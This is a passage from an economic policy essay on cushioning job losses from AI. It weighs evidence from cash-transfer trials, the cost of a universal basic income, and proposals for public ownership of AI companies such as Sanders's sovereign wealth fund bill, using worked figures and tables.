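For each extra dollar of payments, the household's other income fell by 28 cents. The gap between the two payments was $11,400 a year, so a typical household lost about $3,200 of other income and was still about $8,200 better off. People mostly used the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and they reported feeling better only in the first year.

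Smaller payments seem to affect work less. Vivalt and colleagues cite a scheme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month and another that paid new mothers $333, and researchers found no significant effect on employment in either. Growiec and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments and two studies from 2025 that cash usually reduces work only a little. In one of the 2025 studies, just over 100 people in Germany received 1,200 euros a month for three years and worked about as many hours as a comparison group.

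A 5% drop in hours is a real loss while employers need those hours, but society loses much less if AI can do the job for a tenth of the wage. The American trial is less encouraging for people who want another job, because the payments lengthened periods without work by 0.8 months, from an average of 7.8 months in the comparison group.

Alaska has the longest record. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, around $2,000 a person according to *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023). *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a composite of other states, the method that Matti and Zhou used for BerkShares. It found no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu's explanation is that some people work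 less because they have more money, while others find work because their neighbours are spending more. Consistent with this, employment did better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state. But $2,000 a year is a sixth of what the American trial paid, so the Alaskan results are weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on.

### When the money comes from outside

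In all three places, the money came from a source other than local taxpayers. The charity GiveDirectly paid out the $11 million in Kenya, according to the Jain Family Institute's *Johannes Haushofer*. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in the American trial, according to *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*, from the University of Toronto's Department of Economics. Alaska's money came from oil.

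A national scheme has to take the money from people in the same economy. Suppose a government taxes one household $1,000 and pays it to another. If the recipient spends $900 of it and the taxpayer cuts spending by $500, total spending in shops rises by only $400. The Kenyan villages got the whole $1,000 from abroad, so the $2.50 they gained for each dollar doesn't show what a tax-funded payment would do for a country.

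The trials also leave out the effect of the taxes on work. A participant in Texas received $12,000 a year and paid no extra tax. Under a national scheme, the average adult would pay about as much in extra tax as he or she received, and so would be no richer and no better able to afford shorter hours. But a tax on wages would also reduce what people earned from each hour of work. The total effect on work could therefore be smaller or larger than in the trial.

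The 1,000 recipients, scattered over 19 counties, were also too few to affect rents. If every tenant in Chicago received $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents wherever builders could not add flats, and so take part of the payment. The evidence from Kenya on prices in general is more reassuring, but the villages there were not as short of building land as a large city is.

Basic income would also leave one cause of displacement in place. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that it increases what people buy but does not change any firm's choice between a worker and a machine. It could still protect the people who lose their jobs, which is reason enough to have it.

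### $1,000 a month for every American adult

Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic nomination for president in 2020, proposed $1,000 a month for every adult because he expected automation to take a third of American jobs within 12 years, as Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) recounts. With roughly 270 million adults and a GDP of about $32 trillion, the cost would be:

270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year, or about 10% of GDP

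American taxes would have to rise from about 25% of GDP to 35%. By Korinek and Lockwood's figures, consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so a tax on all of it would need a rate of some 15% to pay for the scheme, on top of existing taxes:

| Monthly payment | Yearly cost | Share of GDP | Extra tax on all consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1.6 trillion | 5% | 8% |
| $1,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 15% |
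| $2,000 | $6.5 trillion | 20% | 30% |

The full cost exaggerates the burden, because most people would both pay the tax and receive the payment. An investor who spends $1 million a year would pay about $150,000 in extra tax and get $12,000 back. Someone living on the payment alone would also pay the tax, and could buy about $10,400 worth of goods at the old prices. However, no government taxes all consumption, and rent and health care make up a large part of it. If the tax covered only half of consumption, funding $1,000 a month would require a 30% rate.

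A universal payment of $12,000 a year would replace only about a fifth of a typical full-time American wage. A government could give displaced workers far more if it paid only them. Paying 5 million people $3,000 a month would cost $180 billion a year, less than 0.6% of GDP. But officials would have to decide who counts as displaced. A laid-off translator can show them an old payslip, but a 23-year-old whom nobody hired has no such proof, and so far AI seems to have hurt people like that most. A universal payment would reach them without any test but would cost eighteen times as much.

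### Whether the payment would last

Governments have reason to look after workers, who pay taxes and can strike. Irwin and colleagues fear that a state that earned its revenue from AI would have little reason to look after its people. They compare it to countries that depend on oil revenue, and say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. The comparison is still partly right, since what Saudi citizens receive depends on a ruler they cannot vote out.

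Workers displaced by AI could not defend cash transfers by threatening to strike, but in a democracy they could still vote for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI even if AI systems come to control much of the economy. Pensions and disability benefits support this argument. The United States has paid monthly Social Security pensions since 1940 and disability benefits since 1957, mostly to people who could not threaten to stop work.

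But workers fund those benefits, and most of them expect to be old one day. Most voters never expected to need cash aid for poor families, and in 1996 Congress ended the guaranteed right to it and put a time limit on federally funded payments. The best argument for paying all adults despite the expense is that 270 million people would have a reason to defend the payment. A cheap scheme for 5 million displaced workers would depend on the goodwill of everybody else.

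Workers displaced by AI might not vote for wider transfers. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why exposure to automation seems to increase support for right-wing populist parties, which often oppose them. Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend by about half in 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, even though nearly every resident receives it.

A payment can also shrink relative to the economy without anybody voting to cut it. If the economy grew by 5% a year and the payment stayed at $1,000, its cost would fall from 10% of GDP to about 6% in ten years, and recipients would fall behind everyone whose income came from capital. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking the payment to total income from capital, though they expect the owners of capital to lobby against the link.

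## Public ownership of AI companies and compute

If the public owned part of the AI companies, its income from them would rise and fall with their profits. Proposals for public ownership take three forms. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on everyone's behalf, and the state decides how to use the returns. Universal basic capital gives each citizen income-earning assets, such as shares. A public data centre gives people computing time, which they may or may not be able to turn into money.

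### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens, from least to most:

1. **Philanthropy:** the owners of the machines give money away because they choose to.
2. **Basic income:** citizens elect the politicians who tax and regulate the companies.
3. **Sovereign wealth fund:** the state also votes as a shareholder, and collects its dividends even if a company moves abroad.
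4. **Universal basic capital:** citizens vote and collect dividends themselves.
5. **Universal basic capital with kill switches:** each citizen can also shut down some of the machines, much as workers can strike.

They include the kill switches mainly to show how far the principle could go. They care about control because, like Irwin and colleagues, they see a risk that a state will stop looking after people whose work has lost its value, though they don't think this is inevitable.

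The order of the middle steps is debatable. Trammell and Ho accept that a fund that uses its votes aggressively could give citizens more control than shares held individually would. If 340 million Americans split half of an AI company equally, each would have one vote in 680 million.

Even if owning capital is safer than relying on a monthly payment, the state could pay cash and let people buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons for handing over the capital instead. People used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership could give a few people dangerous power, so spreading ownership would protect everyone. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers can.

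These reasons are weaker for someone who has just lost a wage and has rent to pay. That person would probably sell the shares, perhaps at a bad price. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, many sold them for very little. A ban on selling would prevent this, but the shares would then provide only dividends, much like a small basic income, along with voting rights.

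### Half of every large AI company

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips inside them or advanced robots. Each company would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of it. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100, which would take no cash from the company but would reduce its existing owners' stake to half. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, which seems far too short for a company like Google.

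The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, based that figure on share values at the time. Divided among about 340 million people, it comes to:

$7 trillion / 340 million = about $20,600 each

4% of $20,600 = about $820 a year

The bill sets the payout at 5%, or just over $1,000, but 4% is safer if the fund is meant to last. Norway's government aims to spend only about 3% of its oil fund a year.

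A payment of $820 a year would not replace a wage. But the total, $280 billion a year, would more than cover the cost of paying 5 million displaced workers $3,000 a month, which is $180 billion a year. The bill lets Congress decide how to use the money and requires it to approve the spending, so the payments would depend on politicians, as a basic income would.

The fund would also need cash to pay out, but *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) points out that technology companies pay very small dividends. If they paid 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. For the fund to receive $280 billion, the companies would have to pay $560 billion in dividends, because half would go to other shareholders. That is nearly as much as the roughly $600 billion in AI investment projected for the United States in 2026, according to the Congressional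 Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

The fund could sell shares instead. Cameron argues that the government must therefore choose between spending the money and keeping its influence, but the government could give up that influence slowly. If the fund sold 4% of its shares each year, it would still own about a third of each company after ten years.

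Sanders's office calls the levy a one-time tax, but the Senate bill also requires a company to give the fund a free share for every share it issues later. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it already owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. Normally the old shares would still be worth $100 billion. Under the bill, the fund would also get $10 billion worth of new shares, and the old ones would fall to $90 billion. The private owners would bear half of that loss, so raising $10 billion would cost them $5 billion. AI companies that rely on selling shares to pay for data centres would find it much more expensive to grow.

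BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional if it passed.

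Public ownership of AI companies is more popular than its progress suggests. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans wanted AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). Looking ahead to the 2028 election, progressives are already considering how they might use government stakes in companies (Mueller, 2026, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*).

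### Smaller stakes and gifts of shares

In April 2026, OpenAI called for a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* welcomed the fund as a way to spread ownership as wages lose importance. OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August, it awarded grants to 14 outside projects, one of which will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership and other models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the results will come in 2027.

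Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman told Sanders he wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support 50%. He later suggested that all leading American developers give 5% to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. Tom's Hardware valued OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion and noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $125 per American, which would yield $5 a year at 4%.

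Even that offer is uncertain. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected the plan. President Trump said in June that the public would "become very rich" from AI, but in an October interview he said only that he might take stakes in the companies. His administration has made 30 investments, worth $27 billion in total, in firms such as Intel and U.S. Steel. Schena says the income goes to the government with no specific purpose, and that no current rule would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work.

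Children's savings accounts come closest to universal basic capital in practice. The US government opened Trump Accounts in July 2026, with $1,000 for each American baby born between 2025 and 2028, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts*. Shotwell, SpaceX's president, promised one share, then worth $165, to each of more than 2 million children (Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*). By law the accounts may hold only broad American index funds, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025), so the shares may have to be sold before the gift can go into the accounts.

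An index fund already includes a good deal of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At 7% a year, a $1,000 deposit would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. That would give the child a useful start, but it would not help a worker who loses a job in the meantime.

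Some retired public employees may benefit from AI shares. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reported in October that several large public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic long before any of the wealth fund proposals took effect.

### Data centres the public owns

Britain already owns a large AI computer. The government put £225 million into Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers can apply to use it free of charge.

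Somebody still has to pay to run and replace it. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, so if it ran constantly and electricity cost 20p per kilowatt-hour, the main costs would be:

| Yearly cost | £ million |
|---|---|
| Replacing the machine after five years | 45 |
| Electricity | 9 |
| Total, before staff and repairs | 54 |

That is about £1.13 for each of the 48 million chip-hours it can provide in a year. If half those hours went unused, each hour used would cost roughly twice as much.

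The loss of value is by far the largest item, and the five-year lifespan is only a common accounting assumption. Strong rents for Nvidia's H100 in 2026 suggest that some chips stay useful for longer. But if the machine became obsolete after three years, replacing it would cost £75 million a year. A share fund that spends 4% of its value a year may last indefinitely, while the owner of a data centre written off over five years must set aside 20% of its cost each year to replace it.

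The European Union is planning much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. The EU will partner with private companies, which are expected to supply most of the money. Its smaller AI factories already offer start-ups and small firms free computing time for research.

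Even €30 billion worth of data centres would be a tiny source of income. If they earned 10% a year after all costs, including the chips' loss in value, they would make €3 billion a year. That is less than €7 for each of the EU's 450 million residents, and the private partners would take much of it.

If the state gives computing time away, it gives up the income from selling it. A university laboratory or a new company could gain a lot from free computing time, but most displaced workers would have as little direct use for it as for Altman's compute credits. Public compute makes more sense as a way to support research and stop private cloud companies from charging too much.

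### Overpriced shares and missing profits

The Congressional Research Service warns that American share prices were historically high in August 2026, and that canals, railways and the early internet drew too much investment before prices crashed. If the companies in Sanders's fund lost half their value, the 4% payment would fall from $820 to $410.

Sanders's office says the companies would bear such losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would still be $3.5 trillion smaller, and people who had come to rely on the payment would lose half of it. The bill bases payments on the fund's average value over a single year, so they would fall quickly. Alaska softens such falls by using a five-year average.

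Buying shares with borrowed money would be riskier. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) notes that economists on the left and right have warned that an American fund would add to the national debt, because the government already runs a deficit. If the government borrowed $1 trillion to buy AI shares and they lost half their value, it would still owe the full $1 trillion.

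AI could also transform the economy without making much money for AI companies. Suppose AI does work for which employers used to pay $1 trillion in wages, and running it costs $100 billion. A company with no competitors might charge $900 billion, while strong competition might push the price down to $120 billion:

| Billion dollars a year | One seller | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI service | 900 | 120 |
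| AI companies' profit | 800 | 20 |
| Fund's half of the profit | 400 | 10 |
| Saved by the firms that use AI | 100 | 880 |

Workers lose $1 trillion in both cases. When AI companies face strong competition, most of the gain goes to the firms that use AI, or to their customers if those firms compete too. A fund that owned a slice of every listed company would capture some of what the user firms keep, and a crash in AI shares would hurt it less than a fund that owned only AI companies. It would miss savings that reach customers as lower prices, but a consumption tax would capture some of those when customers spent the money on something else.

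### Owner and regulator

A government that owns AI companies loses money when it regulates them strictly. If a safety law reduced the companies' value by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $80. Politicians would have to defend that cut to every resident.

Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder as insurance against regulation. Tom's Hardware reported Altman's 5% idea days after Washington had delayed the release of one of OpenAI's models, which fits this suspicion. The timing could also be a coincidence, because OpenAI had proposed a public fund months earlier.

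Governments already face part of this conflict without owning any shares. The American government takes 21% of company profits in tax, and many governments earn a great deal from cigarettes while regulating them ever more tightly. Owning half of the industry would make this conflict much stronger, especially if voters received a payment that depended on the shares.

Sanders's bill tries to solve this by giving the fund's managers other goals. The fund would appoint as many directors as its shares allowed, and they could put worker welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of a company's profits. A commission would publish its votes every quarter. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down.

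Cameron replies that the fund would not be worth $7 trillion once investors knew that the new half-owner meant to slow the business. That seems right, so the fund cannot provide both the highest payments and the strictest oversight. Cameron also asks why the government would not simply pass safety laws. One reason to own shares instead is that a shareholder keeps its vote when a company moves abroad, as Trammell and Ho point out. For companies that stay, ordinary laws would be simpler.

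The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, worries that rival companies would coordinate if their boards included directors with identical goals. The bill forbids such coordination, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. It also expects the government to protect established companies from new ones. Under the bill, though, an American newcomer would have to give the fund half its shares once its sales passed $200 million, so the government would have less reason to block it. A foreign rival might never give the fund any shares, which would give the government a reason to keep out cheap foreign AI.

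Norway faced a similar problem with oil. In 1972 it set up a state company to produce oil and a separate agency to supervise the industry. The wealth fund it created later may invest only abroad, so Norway does not regulate most of the companies it owns shares in. The United States could also separate the regulator from the fund, but a fund of American AI shares would still own part of the companies the government regulates.

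### How far AI resembles oil

Norway and Alaska show that a public fund can last for decades, and both have far more money per person than Sanders's fund would:

| Fund | Value per person | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | $390,000 | $15,600 |
| Alaska | about $123,000 | about $4,900 |
| Sanders's proposal | about $20,600 | about $820 |

The Norwegian figure comes from Zuckerman, and the Alaskan one is the $91 billion that Schena reports divided by about 740,000 residents. Neither place pays its residents the amount in the last column. Norway uses the money for its national budget. Alaska set its 2026 dividend at $1,200 because the state also spends the fund's earnings on public services. An American government short of tax revenue would face the same pressure to spend the money on its own budget.

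Oil is an easier source of public wealth than AI. Norway's government owned the oil under the sea before anybody drilled, and it could tax oil companies' profits at 78% because they could not move the oilfields. AI companies can move some of their work, and much of their value comes from research and equipment that private investors paid for. An oil well also needs less new investment once it is running, while AI companies keep spending heavily to compete.

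Sanders argues that AI is a public resource because companies trained it on humanity's books, art and computer code. This is a fair reason for the public to share in the profits. But those works came from all over the world, so his argument doesn't explain why only Americans should receive the money.

Most countries have no leading AI company to take shares from. They can buy foreign shares, as Norway does, but must pay the full price. To give each resident $800 a year at 4%, a country of 10 million people would need a $200 billion fund, equal to most of Greece's annual economic output.

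Byrne (2026), a Labour member of parliament, suggests a cheaper way for Britain in *A Piece of the Machine*. A National AI Dividend Fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps a private AI company. Grid connections are a good example, because Britain is short of them. Ofgem, the energy regulator, said in July 2026 that 315 more data-centre projects had applied for one, and companies like Microsoft have been offered connection dates as late as 2033. A company might give up some shares in return for a connection that let it open years earlier.

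That bargain is more like selling oil than Sanders's levy is, because the public would be selling something scarce that it controls. How much Britain could ask for depends on how much companies want to build there, since they could take their data centres to a country that asks for less. Byrne's fund is still a proposal. The British government's existing Sovereign AI Fund, which he wants to expand, has £500 million, or about £7 per resident. If it paid out 4% a year, each resident would get about 30p annually.
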